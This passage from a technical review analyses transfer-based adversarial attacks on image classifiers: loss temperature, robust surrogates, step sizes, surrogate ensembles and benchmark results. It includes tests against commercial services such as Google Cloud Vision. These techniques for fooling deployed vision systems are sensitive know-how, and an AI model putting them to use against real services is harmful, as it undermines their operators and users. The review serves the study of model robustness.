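From ResNet-50, a moderate temperature beats the logit loss by about six points, so some pressure on rival classes seems to help there, but it doesn't help from VGG-16. The experiment can't show whether the larger margin or the wider spread improves transfer, since both change with T. But a larger margin alone doesn't easily explain why the loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* transfers worse, since that loss directly widens the margin over the strongest rival.

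Temperature also helps generators. Weng and colleagues trained Naseer's generator on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and no pictures of the target class. Its average success rate on four unseen networks was 76 percent with ordinary cross-entropy and 90 percent with T = 5, compared with 80 percent for Naseer's own loss. The size of the gradient can matter here because training adds up gradients from many pictures, and under ordinary cross-entropy the pictures that already fool the surrogate contribute very little.

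Other changes to the attack also narrow the gap between cross-entropy and the logit loss. In each iteration, Zeng and colleagues attack the whole image and nine randomly chosen blocks of it, each with the rest of the image blanked out. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 with 200 iterations, this raised the success rate from 11.3 to 50.6 percent with cross-entropy and from 36.3 to 54.2 percent with the logit loss. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the method uses ten versions of the image instead of one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports almost the same improvement for cross-entropy on this pair, to 50.3 percent, by fine-tuning the finished image. Such improvements should not be possible if the gradient of cross-entropy had really vanished.

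### Slightly robust surrogates

Changing the surrogate can help more than changing the loss. The earlier comparison by Springer and colleagues between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a slightly robust one used cross-entropy, but they also tested the logit loss with the same settings. Their unseen models included two transformers, ViT and CLIP. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into ImageNet's classes.

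In the results table, 0.1 and 1 are the maximum perturbation sizes, measured by overall length, used in the surrogate's adversarial training.

| Unseen model | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust to 0.1 | Robust to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

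With an ordinary surrogate, the attack with 300 iterations and the better loss reached the target class on CLIP for 4 images in 1,000. A slightly robust surrogate raised that to 112, and a more robust one to 267, with the same number of gradient evaluations. Training robust networks adversarially takes a lot of computation, but the team used ones that other researchers had already released.

Which of the two losses works better also depends on the surrogate. With the surrogate robust to perturbations of size 1, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional networks (a class that includes VGG, ResNet and Inception). Images computed on a robust network may not drive its confidence as close to 100 percent, which would make cross-entropy's gradient shrink less.

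To find out what the networks have in common, Springer's team ran an attack that ignored labels. They altered a picture until the responses in the surrogate's last layer before the logits matched its responses to an unrelated picture. Then they measured the cosine similarity between an unseen network's responses to the two pictures. For VGG-16, the average similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one robust to perturbations of size 0.1, and 0.33 with one robust to perturbations of size 5. For ViT, the three values were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

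The patterns that a slightly robust network uses therefore seem to overlap with those of many other networks, while two ordinary networks may share few. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose attack produced images with recognizable features of the target class when it started from random noise and had no perturbation limit. An untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing fragile patterns, but a targeted one apparently has to add something that different networks recognize. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) instead focuses on the smoothness of the surrogate's loss surface and the similarity of its gradients to the unseen model's. The same properties made undertrained and smoothed networks good surrogates for untargeted attacks.

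Exact rates should be read with caution, because two teams measured very different ones when transferring attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 with the logit loss and 300 iterations. Springer's team measured 43.6 percent on Inception v3 and 40.0 percent on VGG-16, while Weng's measured 10.9 and 62.4 percent. The teams used different images and evidently different copies of the networks or different ways of resizing the images, and those details can matter as much as the loss.

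### Too little compute or dissimilar models

Across the twelve pairs in the first table, the average success rate with cross-entropy and 20 iterations was 6.0 percent. Increasing the iterations to 300 raised it to 9.5 percent, switching to the logit loss at 20 iterations raised it to 8.4 percent, and doing both raised it to 22.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore required both more iterations and the logit loss. All of these attacks already included random resizing, without which the extra iterations would probably not have helped.

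The effect varied widely between pairs of models. The two changes together removed about 60 percent of the failures in transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but fewer than 3 percent from Inception v3 to DenseNet-121. For pairs like the first, the belief of 2020 was largely a result of stopping early with an unsuitable loss. Gu and colleagues give this explanation, and the benchmark by Wang and colleagues now allows 300 iterations for targeted attacks. For pairs like the second, the main obstacle seems to be that the models are dissimilar.

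Targeted attacks can be made to transfer better between dissimilar models, though. Weng and colleagues also tested ODI, which projects the image onto a three-dimensional object, such as a pillow or a book, before computing the gradient. With ODI and the logit loss, success rose from 1.3 to 37.0 percent from VGG-16 to Inception v3, from 10.9 to 67.4 percent from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, and from 3.0 to 17.4 percent from Inception v3 to DenseNet-121. Since the surrogates and the unseen models were of the same types as before, much of the earlier failure came from fitting details of the surrogate that a change of viewpoint destroys.

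Zeng and colleagues found that targeted attacks also transfer poorly because they often concentrate their evidence for the target class in one part of the image while the unseen network responds to another. They mapped which parts most influenced each network's score for that class. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the surrogate's area covered on average only 38 percent of ResNet-50's. Attacking separate blocks of the image raised this coverage to 65 percent and the success rate on ResNet-50 from 0.3 to 16.4 percent.

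Even these improved attacks rarely succeeded against adversarially trained networks. ODI with the logit loss, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, reached the target class on 0.7 percent of images for an adversarially trained Inception v3 and 1.7 percent for an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Springer's team found that attacks from ordinary surrogates also failed on strongly robust networks, but that success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

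## 2022 to 2026: overfitting, or steps that are too small?

The targeted attacks that ran for 300 iterations used a fixed step size of 2, so a pixel could reach the perturbation limit of ε = 16 in eight steps, leaving many iterations to correct earlier steps. Most untargeted attacks divided the limit by the number of iterations, setting α = ε/T. Adding iterations therefore made every step smaller, and a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Zhang, Benz and colleagues argued in 2022 that I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM at least partly because of these smaller steps, and that more iterations improve transfer if the step size doesn't shrink.

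### How α = ε/T shrinks the perturbation

T steps of ε/T add up to exactly ε, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if all T signs agree. If r of the steps go the other way, the net change is

ε · (T − r)/T − ε · r/T = ε · (1 − 2r/T)

With ten iterations, one step in the opposite direction leaves the value 0.8ε from where it started, or 12.8 when ε is 16. Two such steps leave it 9.6 away, and five return it to where it started. FGSM takes only one step, so it changes nearly every value by the full 16.

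A simple model shows how this adds up over a picture. Suppose each step goes in a value's preferred direction with probability p, independently of the other steps, and let m = 2p − 1. The root-mean-square change per value is then

ε · √( m² + (1 − m²)/T )

The table gives the result for ε = 16.

| Iterations | Signs at random (p = 0.5) | Three in four agree (p = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 16.0 | 16.0 |
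| 2 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 8.6 |

Successive signs in a real attack aren't independent, so the exact numbers mean little, but the perturbation still ends up smaller whenever signs disagree. Comparing one iteration with ten under this rule therefore also compares a large perturbation with a smaller one. The 2016 transfer tests left only a little more room. They took 20 steps of 1 toward a limit of 16, so a pixel could still reach the limit if at most two of its steps went the opposite way.

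A larger fixed step removes the problem. With α = 4, a value can cross from one limit to the other in eight steps, and clipping holds it at the limit if later steps push it further. An early reversal therefore doesn't prevent the value from reaching the limit.

### Changing one setting at a time

Zhang, Benz and colleagues used ResNet-50 to generate untargeted I-FGSM images from the 1,000 development pictures in the 2017 contest, with ε = 16, and varied the step size and the number of iterations separately. More iterations at a fixed step size raised the transfer rate until it levelled off. Larger steps also raised it when the number of iterations was fixed, especially when that number was small. With enough iterations, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. Extra iterations also improved transfer when the team added momentum, random resizing or blurred gradients.

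The transfer rate also rose and fell with the perturbation's L2 norm, which for images of a given size is proportional to the root-mean-square change per value. The team points out that the norm can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM already has nearly the largest L2 norm that the limit allows. If only the norm mattered, I-FGSM could never transfer better than FGSM.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 pictures, the same limit and a ResNet-50 surrogate, but kept α = ε/T. This allows a rough comparison of transfer rates.

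| Unseen model | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6 | MI-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6 | I-FGSM, 20 steps of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 77.3% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 34.8% |

The last column comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues, and the others come from Wang's team. With longer steps and twice the gradient evaluations, the plain attack goes from well behind FGSM to ahead of it on all three networks, and it overtakes the momentum attack on two. Step size may not account for the whole difference, because the two teams may have used different trained copies of the networks, and the VGG-16 in the last column has batch normalization.

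Zhang, Benz and colleagues also disputed the supposed trade-off between strength on the surrogate and transfer. Success rates can't separate attacks that all reach 100 percent on the surrogate, so they measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking, from 1 at the top to 1,000 at the bottom. They compared three losses, including a new one that raises the cross-entropy of the correct class relative to the average over all classes. On ResNet-50, the average rank was 390 with the loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with the new loss. On the unseen DenseNet-121, the ranks were 15, 34 and 72, so the attacks that were stronger on the surrogate also pushed the correct class further down on the other network. However, they did not fool DenseNet-121 more often, with ordinary transfer rates of 76.5, 75.4 and 75.8 percent.

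Xie, Wang and colleagues had already dropped α = ε/T in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), where they kept a large constant step and added iterations. With steps of 1.6, clipping begins at the eleventh iteration, but they argued that the extra iterations gain more than clipping loses. They still described the large step as a way to prevent overfitting.

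### What remains of overfitting

The strongest evidence for overfitting at a fixed step size comes from an appendix by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. They ran targeted attacks on three ensembles with ε = 20 and counted how often the target class reached an unseen network's top five. With steps of 5, attacks with many iterations did worse than attacks with few. The α = ε/T rule can't explain this, because the step size was fixed. Wu's team suggested that the longer attacks settled on a solution too specific to the surrogates. With large steps, more iterations helped, and the best step size was about 15.

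At that size, three steps can move a pixel value from one limit to the other, so the final image depends mostly on the last few gradients. The attack can hardly converge, which may be why it transfers. Wu's result therefore agrees with Zhang, Benz and colleagues about large steps but not about small ones, since they found in 2022 that more iterations helped even with steps of 1. The 2018 attacks were targeted and used ensembles, while the 2022 experiment was untargeted and used one surrogate, and either difference could matter.

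*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports that I-FGSM weakens with more iterations, while attacks with momentum and random resizing reach full strength within ten. Its standard step size was 1.6. If the longer runs used that step size too, shrinking steps can't explain the decline, and this would be another case of overfitting. The loss matters as well as the step size, since an attack in the same paper that distorts the surrogate's internal features without using class labels kept getting stronger with more iterations.

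Another explanation for the older measurements is that gradients computed near the clean image transfer better than those computed farther away. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) proposes this after attacking ResNet-18 for one to five iterations with α = ε/T. Its attack therefore takes large steps first and small ones later, but the results were still worse than those of FGSM or I-FGSM with a few iterations. The paper attributes this to final steps too small to have much effect.

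Zhang, Yao and Wang tried several such schedules with VGG-16 as the surrogate. At ten iterations, the best schedule for I-FGSM raised its average transfer rate by only 2.3 percentage points, and the best one for MI-FGSM raised its rate by 4.3. These tests don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a large first step also limits how much later reversals can shrink the perturbation. In the best schedule for MI-FGSM, each step is about 37 percent as long as the one before. The first step takes up 63 percent of the limit, so all the later steps together can't fully undo it.

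The same paper also varied the step size, but only between 0.8 and 1.2 times ε/T. At 1.2 times, a value that reverses once in ten steps usually ends at 15.4 instead of 12.8. Several momentum attacks improved, as expected if the usual steps are too small, but the range is too narrow to test steps of 4 or more.

The evidence for momentum is somewhat weaker than it seemed, because the original comparison by Dong and colleagues used α = ε/T. At that step size, a better direction can't be separated from the larger perturbation that results when steps reverse less often. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) describes attacks that use past gradients to set the size of each step, whereas momentum uses them to set the direction. As iterations increased, transfer stayed roughly stable for these attacks but fell for I-FGSM. This suggests that step size alone can produce much of the stability credited to momentum.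 A proper test would compare attacks with and without momentum, using large steps for both and perturbations of equal L2 norm.

The evidence for altering the picture before computing each gradient is stronger. Using 20 steps of size 4 on ResNet-50, Zhang, Benz and colleagues added momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients to the attack. Transfer to DenseNet-121 rose from 75.4 to 99.3 percent, and transfer to Inception v3 rose from 34.8 to 82.4 percent. Both versions of the attack used 20 gradient evaluations, and their steps were large enough to cover the distance needed. Averaging over nearby points, as variance tuning does, also helps the attack benefit from more iterations. In tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, variance tuning kept improving up to 20 iterations, the most they tried, even though the steps were getting smaller.

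### Four commercial services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested whether laboratory findings held on four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The researchers computed 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks, recognizing objects and classifying faces by gender, using nine attacks and 180 combinations of attack and surrogate. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the scale used here, which left some visible noise.

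Measuring success is harder on a service than on an ImageNet network, because a service returns several labels from a very large vocabulary. The team used ten ImageNet classes and listed by hand the labels from each service that corresponded to each class. It ignored labels with confidence below 50 percent for Google and AWS, and below 10 percent for the other two. An image counted as misclassified if no remaining label fitted the correct class, and as matched if any fitted the wrong class the surrogate had predicted.

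The first two columns of results are averages over all the attacks on ResNet surrogates. The last comes from a test with random changes.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

One-step attacks did better than iterative ones. FGSM caused misclassification about 7 percentage points more often than its ten-step version, and the difference was similar for the attack toward the least likely class. FGSM also did better than the ten-step attack at changing the gender a service reported. The researchers concluded that attacks transfer badly when they use too much information about the surrogate, which is close to the overfitting explanation.

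The researchers' own measurements suggest a simpler explanation, the overall size of the perturbation. Attacks with larger L2 norms generally had higher misclassification rates, and the correlation between the two exceeded 0.8. For the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, the correlation was at most 0.41, and it became slightly negative after controlling for L2. Laboratory researchers such as Su and colleagues had recommended raising the L∞ limit to improve transfer, but on the services this seems to have helped only if the attack made larger changes to many values.

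The paper defends its ten iterations by noting that all the iterative attacks reached the limit. But an image reaches an L∞ limit as soon as one of its values has changed by the maximum amount, even if most of the others have changed far less.

For the random test, the researchers changed every value by plus or minus 0.1 at random, without using gradients. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture and stopped when one fooled the surrogate. Because every value changed by the full 0.1, the L2 norm was the largest possible at that limit. The misclassification rates were far above the average for the nine attacks, and also above the rates that the study's regression implies for FGSM (about 31 percent on Google, 27 on Baidu, 15 on AWS and 14 on Aliyun). Choosing patterns that fool the surrogate may have helped, and a control with unselected noise would have shown by how much. Still, much of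 what counts as untargeted transfer at this limit seems to come from degrading the picture.

The rule about targeted attacks held up better than the paper suggests. Liu's team reported in 2016 that target classes almost never transfer from a single surrogate, and the researchers count their matching rates as evidence against this. However, most of the matched images came from untargeted attacks, where the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, and Liu's team also found that networks often share such errors. The two attacks that aimed for a chosen class matched less often than most of the untargeted ones. Both also minimize the perturbation, which may have limited their transfer.

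Another rule from laboratory experiments is to increase the wrong class's lead in logits on the surrogate. On the services, this lead predicted success poorly when measured in logits but well when measured in probabilities. One reason may be that scaling up a network's logits doesn't change which class it predicts, so a logit lead of 20 can mean different things on different surrogates.

Attack settings matter on commercial services too. Zhang, Yao and Wang sent Google's service 100 images from each of five attacks computed on VGG-16. With the usual settings, the attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time on average. Tuning settings such as the step size and number of iterations added 11.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 10.8 points their new techniques then added.

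### Benchmarks with equal settings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, reran more than 30 methods under common conditions. They fixed the perturbation limit ε at 8, the step size at 1 and the number of iterations at 100. The steps add up to more than 12 times the limit, so reversals in step direction no longer keep a pixel value from reaching it. They used ten surrogates, including transformers, and 5,000 images that every unseen model classified correctly. They applied each unseen model's usual resizing and cropping to the adversarial images.

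Plain I-FGSM still transferred poorly with a larger total distance. Averaged over the ten surrogates, it fooled unseen models 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for the best combination of image changes and momentum. That combination added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, and resized and shifted the image. It used only one altered copy per iteration, so both attacks needed 100 gradient evaluations. Within this combination, three versions of momentum gave results within 0.04 points of one another.

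The team also equalized the computation for three methods that average many gradients: variance tuning; IR, which penalizes interactions between pixel changes; and TAIG, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture. It gave simple baselines the same kinds of picture changes and the same number of gradient evaluations per iteration as these methods.

All three did worse than their baselines, so their published gains seem to come from averaging over altered images, not from the terms the methods are named after. For IR, this also weakens the practical case for the theory that small interactions cause transfer, though the proof about momentum doesn't depend on it.

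Other gains shrank or vanished when Li's team added the methods to the stronger attack. The table shows how often images computed on ResNet-50 fooled unseen models.

| Added method | With plain I-FGSM | With the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| FIA (disrupts important internal features) | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| NAA (the same aim, with another measure of importance) | 29.7% | 62.0% |
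| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| SGM (more gradient through skip connections) | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| LGV (several surrogates from extra training) | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| MoreBayesian (surrogates sampled after fine-tuning) | 36.6% | 72.9% |

RFA improves the plain attack, I-FGSM, by 40 points but makes the stronger attack 7 points worse. A paper that tested it only with I-FGSM would have reported a very large improvement. MoreBayesian, which Li's team had invented, did best. The benchmark doesn't equalize computation across these methods, so it doesn't account for the extra training that LGV and MoreBayesian use.

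The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 attacks but controls for less. It runs untargeted attacks for ten iterations with ε = 16 and α = 1.6, so a perturbation value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and a single reversal leaves it at 12.8. The benchmark finds that I-FGSM overfits and transfers worst of all the gradient-based methods, but with these settings it can't settle whether overfitting or small steps are responsible.

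Wang's team found that many later methods fail to beat variance tuning with momentum, which has an average success rate of 52.7 percent, compared with 38.3 percent for momentum alone. Ten of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after it score lower. The team takes this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons, but the benchmark doesn't equalize computation either. With the usual 20 nearby points, variance tuning takes 210 gradient evaluations per image, while momentum alone takes ten. AI-FGTM, one of the methods that score lower, also computes only one gradient per iteration, so it is fairer to compare it with momentum alone. It still scores lower, at 36.3 percent.

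Methods that adjust each surrogate's weight in an ensemble gain little over plain averaging. With four surrogates, plain averaging fooled the nine other models and defences 52.2 percent of the time on average, while four methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or reconcile their gradients scored between 43.2 and 52.6 percent. The review nevertheless concludes that such methods outperform plain averaging. The sampling method that Li's team calls MoreBayesian reached 63.0 percent, so its advantage also holds in a benchmark run by others.

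## 2021 to 2026: dividing a fixed budget between models and iterations

Most attacks in those two benchmarks used a single surrogate, although software libraries offer dozens of trained ImageNet classifiers for free. Computation is the main limit, because using more surrogates within a fixed budget means running fewer iterations.

### From one surrogate to 64

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much additional surrogates help. (This is a different team from the 2016 study, despite the shared names.) They collected 64 classifiers of more than 20 designs and drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. They tested the attacks on seven unseen models from other families, including Swin (a transformer) and ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design). The attacks were targeted, with 40 iterations and ε = 8, half the usual limit.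 They used 100 images from the 2017 contest and five target classes: cat, car, ship, deer and bird.

The success rate on each unseen model roughly followed

success = a · log K + c

where a depends on the unseen model and the target class, and c also depends on the attack's settings. Doubling K adds a · log 2, whatever K was before. With the number of iterations fixed, doubling K also doubles the computation, so each doubling of the cost adds the same number of percentage points.

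Late surrogates add far less than early ones. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classifying it, going from 1 surrogate to 64 raised success by more than 30 points, or about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the second surrogate adds 5 points, the last 32 together add another 5 (0.16 each), and a further 30 points would take 4,096 surrogates in total. The gain was more than 70 points against HGD, a denoising defence, and more than 20 against adversarially trained networks.

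The formula describes only the range the team tested, since a success rate can't rise past 100 percent. The fit is also fairly loose, with mean squared errors that correspond to typical misses of 5 to 6 percentage points, about the gain from one doubling against DiffPure. With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which ones the team drew. For untargeted attacks, the team had to lower ε to 2 to see the same pattern, because success quickly approached 100 percent at larger limits.

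In this experiment, adding surrogates also increases the number of times the attack moves the image. The attack, SSA-CWA, goes through the surrogates one at a time in each iteration and makes a small move on a working copy of the image after each one. Over 40 iterations, it makes 40 small moves with one surrogate and 2,560 with 64. It keeps these moves and then adds a main step in their overall direction, so some of the gain could come from the extra moves rather than the extra surrogates. Giving a single surrogate 64 small moves per iteration would have tested this.

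The SSA part of the attack also averages gradients over several copies of the image, each altered in the frequency domain. With 20 copies, the number Yang and colleagues use for SSA, the attack on 64 surrogates would take 51,200 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 800 for one surrogate.

### The 1/K theorem

Liu's team also proved a theorem about large ensembles. Let L(x) be the average loss over every model in some population, and let x\* be the image that minimizes it. An attacker with K surrogates can minimize only the average over those K, which gives a slightly different image, x̂. If the surrogates are independent random draws from the population, the excess loss L(x̂) − L(x\*) falls in proportion to 1/K.

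The reason is easiest to see with one coordinate. At x\*, the models' gradients average to zero, but each individual gradient has some variance σ². The average of K independent gradients has variance σ²/K, so it is typically about σ/√K away from zero. If the loss has curvature h, a gradient error of this size shifts the minimum by about σ/(h√K). Near a minimum, the loss rises by half the curvature times the squared distance, so the expected excess is

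½ · h · σ²/(h²K) = σ²/(2hK)

and it halves each time K doubles.

The independence assumption doesn't hold for downloaded classifiers. The 64 surrogates include eight RegNets and seven VGG networks, and almost all were trained on the same ImageNet images. A seventh VGG adds less new information than an independent draw would. Liu and colleagues also deliberately chose unseen models that differed from the surrogates, so the two groups don't represent the same population. They acknowledge that their models don't strictly meet the assumption and treat the theorem as a sign of convergence, not an explanation of the measured curve.

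Another problem is that the proof sets the gradient to zero at the minimum, which is valid only if the perturbation limit doesn't constrain the minimum. In a real attack, many pixel values end up exactly at the limit. The theorem also describes what happens as K becomes very large, and 64 is probably far too small. For cross-entropy, the paper gives the excess as about D/(2K), where D is the number of values in the picture. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, that is 1,176, but the measured losses ranged only from about 0 to 10.

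### When gradients cancel out

Liu's team found that plain averaging worked less well with many surrogates. After ten iterations of MI-FGSM, the average gradient shrank almost to zero as the number of surrogates rose from 1 to 30. The team calls this gradient conflict. Ordinary networks' gradients point in nearly random directions, so they cancel out and the attack stalls. Success with MI-FGSM still rose as surrogates were added, but it didn't follow the straight line found for methods designed to align the surrogates' gradients.

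A shorter average gradient isn't necessarily a worse one, though. In the invented example from the section on averaging, each network's gradient had a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 5 that was its own. Averaging K surrogates leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the rest to 5/√K:

| Surrogates (K) | Length of the average gradient | Cosine with an unseen model's gradient |
|---|---|---|
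| 1 | 5.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.69 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2.03 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 1.18 | 0.17 |

The gradient loses more than three quarters of its length while its direction improves fourfold. MI-FGSM discards this length anyway, so losing it does no harm by itself. In this example, each doubling also adds about 0.02 to the cosine, even though the cosine can never exceed 0.20. A logarithmic law between 1 and 64 surrogates could likewise be the middle of a curve that flattens later.

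The gradient may have vanished because the attack summed the surrogates' logits, rather than because of conflict. Liu's team describes the plain attack as backpropagating from this sum. With 30 surrogates, summing makes the gaps between logits 30 times as large as averaging does, so the target class's probability approaches 1 much sooner and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, which made transfer much worse in Weng's experiments. If the team's code used the sum, dividing it by the number of surrogates, K, might remove much of the problem.

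Plain averaging has worked with 20 surrogates in untargeted attacks. Using MI-FGSM and averaged logits, Yang and colleagues raised the average success rate from 72.6 to 93.2 percent by going from four surrogates to 20. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* reports results for smaller ensembles, with momentum, random resizing and ε = 8. Across 17 test networks, going from four surrogates to eight raised success from about 56 to 72 percent with plain averaging and from about 66 to 87 percent with CWA, one of the methods designed to reconcile gradients. One of the 17 was also among the eight surrogates, which slightly inflates both gains. CWA seems to make better use of additional surrogates, but plain averaging also improved substantially.

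### Three chosen surrogates against 20 random ones

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of surrogates. They attacked xCiT-nano, a small transformer, with ensembles of up to 20 randomly chosen surrogates. Transfer improved quickly with the first few surrogates, but hardly at all after the fifth. Three well-chosen surrogates scored 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the 20 random ones.

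These scores measure distortion, not success rate. Maho's team takes only the direction of the perturbation and measures how far the image must move along it to fool the unseen model. A score of 1 means the attack needs as little distortion as a white-box attack, and 0 means it needs as much as an attack that uses 2,000 queries and no surrogate. A single random surrogate averaged −0.16 with random resizing. This measure doesn't reward an attack for simply adding more noise, but it makes the result hard to compare with the scaling law. The comparison of 3 with 20 also covers only one unseen model and 100 pictures.

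The team selects surrogates separately for each picture, using the product of two measurements. One is how similar a surrogate's answers are to the unseen model's answers on 200 ordinary pictures. The other is how little distortion the surrogate's perturbation needs to fool the other surrogates in the pool. The average scores for three surrogates, over many unseen models, were:

| How the team chose three surrogates | Score |
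|---|---|
| At random | 0.43 |
| Similarity to the unseen model | 0.59 |
| Transfer to the other surrogates | 0.62 |
| Both measurements | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.72 |

The similarity test requires 200 queries to the unseen model, so an attack that uses it isn't a pure transfer attack. But the test on other surrogates needs no such queries and gives almost all of the improvement.

Selecting the surrogates takes computation, however, because the attacker has to compute a perturbation on every surrogate to measure how well it transfers within the pool. With a pool of 20 and T iterations, this takes 20 × T gradient evaluations, as many as attacking all 20 together. Attacking the best three then takes another 3 × T. Choosing three still saves memory in the final attack and may give a better image.

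Choosing surrogates of different designs takes no measurements at all. *Ensemble Non-Attention* includes a comparison of sets of three surrogates under one attack method, with ε = 8:

| Three surrogates | Success on transformers | Success on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Two convolutional, one transformer | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| One convolutional, two transformers | 37.9% | 41.8% |
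| Three transformers | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Replacing one convolutional surrogate with a transformer doubled the success rate on unseen transformers without lowering it on convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a fourth surrogate to three convolutional networks. Against the transformer DeiT-B, adding another ResNet raised success from 58.8 to 63.7 percent, while adding the transformer CaiT raised it to 93.8 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the unseen model's design should therefore include both convolutional networks and transformers before adding more of either.

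An attacker who can query the unseen model can also adjust how much each surrogate counts. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) start with equal weights, send the resulting image to the unseen model, and use its response to raise or lower one surrogate's weight at a time. With 20 surrogates, their targeted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after about three queries per image. Each query requires a new attack on the whole ensemble, so three queries at ten iterations each would take 600 gradient evaluations. The small number of adjustments needed suggests that some weighting of a moderately large pool usually works, but that equal weights often fail.

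### Drawing new surrogates in each iteration

An ensemble attack normally uses the same surrogates in every iteration. Yang and colleagues' Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) instead draws K surrogates at random from a pool of S in each iteration, averages their logits and takes an ordinary momentum step. The number of gradient evaluations depends only on K, so a larger pool adds none. Two teams in the 2017 contest also varied the surrogates between iterations, but they did so to leave out networks that the attack had already fooled.

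The main test ran untargeted attacks for ten iterations at ε = 16, using a pool of 20 convolutional networks. The unseen models were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences.

| Surrogates per iteration | Gradient evaluations per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 2, drawn from 20 | 20 | 85.5% |
| 4, always the same | 40 | 72.6% |
| 4, drawn from 20 | 40 | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 200 | 93.2% |

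With 40 evaluations, drawing new surrogates gained 15.8 points over keeping the same four. This is about three quarters of the gain from attacking all 20, with a fifth of the computation. Drawing only two at a time beat the fixed four with half as many evaluations. In that version, the ten iterations covered all 20 surrogates exactly once. With ordinary random draws, drawing two at a time reached 83.5 percent in one test and 82.4 percent in another in the same paper.

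The fixed four may not have been a good choice, which would exaggerate the advantage of drawing four from 20. In a separate test, Yang's team used four networks from different families, a ResNet, a VGG, a DenseNet and a DPN. On the six unseen models that appear in both tests, the average is 66.7 percent for the original four, 71.9 percent for the diverse four and 85.3 percent for four drawn from 20. A better choice of four accounts for perhaps a quarter of the difference between the original four and four drawn from 20.

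Momentum probably explains why the attack works. By the end, the running sum includes, with equal weight, gradients from every surrogate the attack has drawn. The expected number of different surrogates over T iterations is

S · (1 − ((S − K)/S)^T)

which is 17.9 for four draws from 20 and ten iterations, and 13.0 for two. The final steps thus follow something close to an average over the whole pool, although the attack computed the gradients at different points along the way.

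The formula also helps explain why enlarging the pool brings diminishing gains. Success with K = 4 rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 surrogates and more slowly from 20 to 40. In ten iterations, an attack that draws four surrogates at a time from 40 uses only 26 of them on average. It would need more iterations to benefit from the rest.

With a pool of only four networks, drawing three at a time and using all four both averaged 45.2 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for a fixed set of three. A method that learned which surrogates to draw reached 83.0 percent with K = 2 and S = 20, slightly less than random drawing. This is consistent with Maho's result, because Maho's team chose surrogates for one particular image and unseen model and kept them, while a rotating attack benefits from covering the whole pool.

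### More models or more copies

The same experiments allow a comparison that few papers make, between spending computation on surrogates and spending it on altered copies of the picture. All of these attacks ran for ten iterations:

| Surrogates per iteration | Copies or nearby points | Gradient evaluations | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, fixed, with random resizing | 1 | 40 | 86.5% |
| 4, drawn from 20, with random resizing | 1 | 40 | 90.6% |
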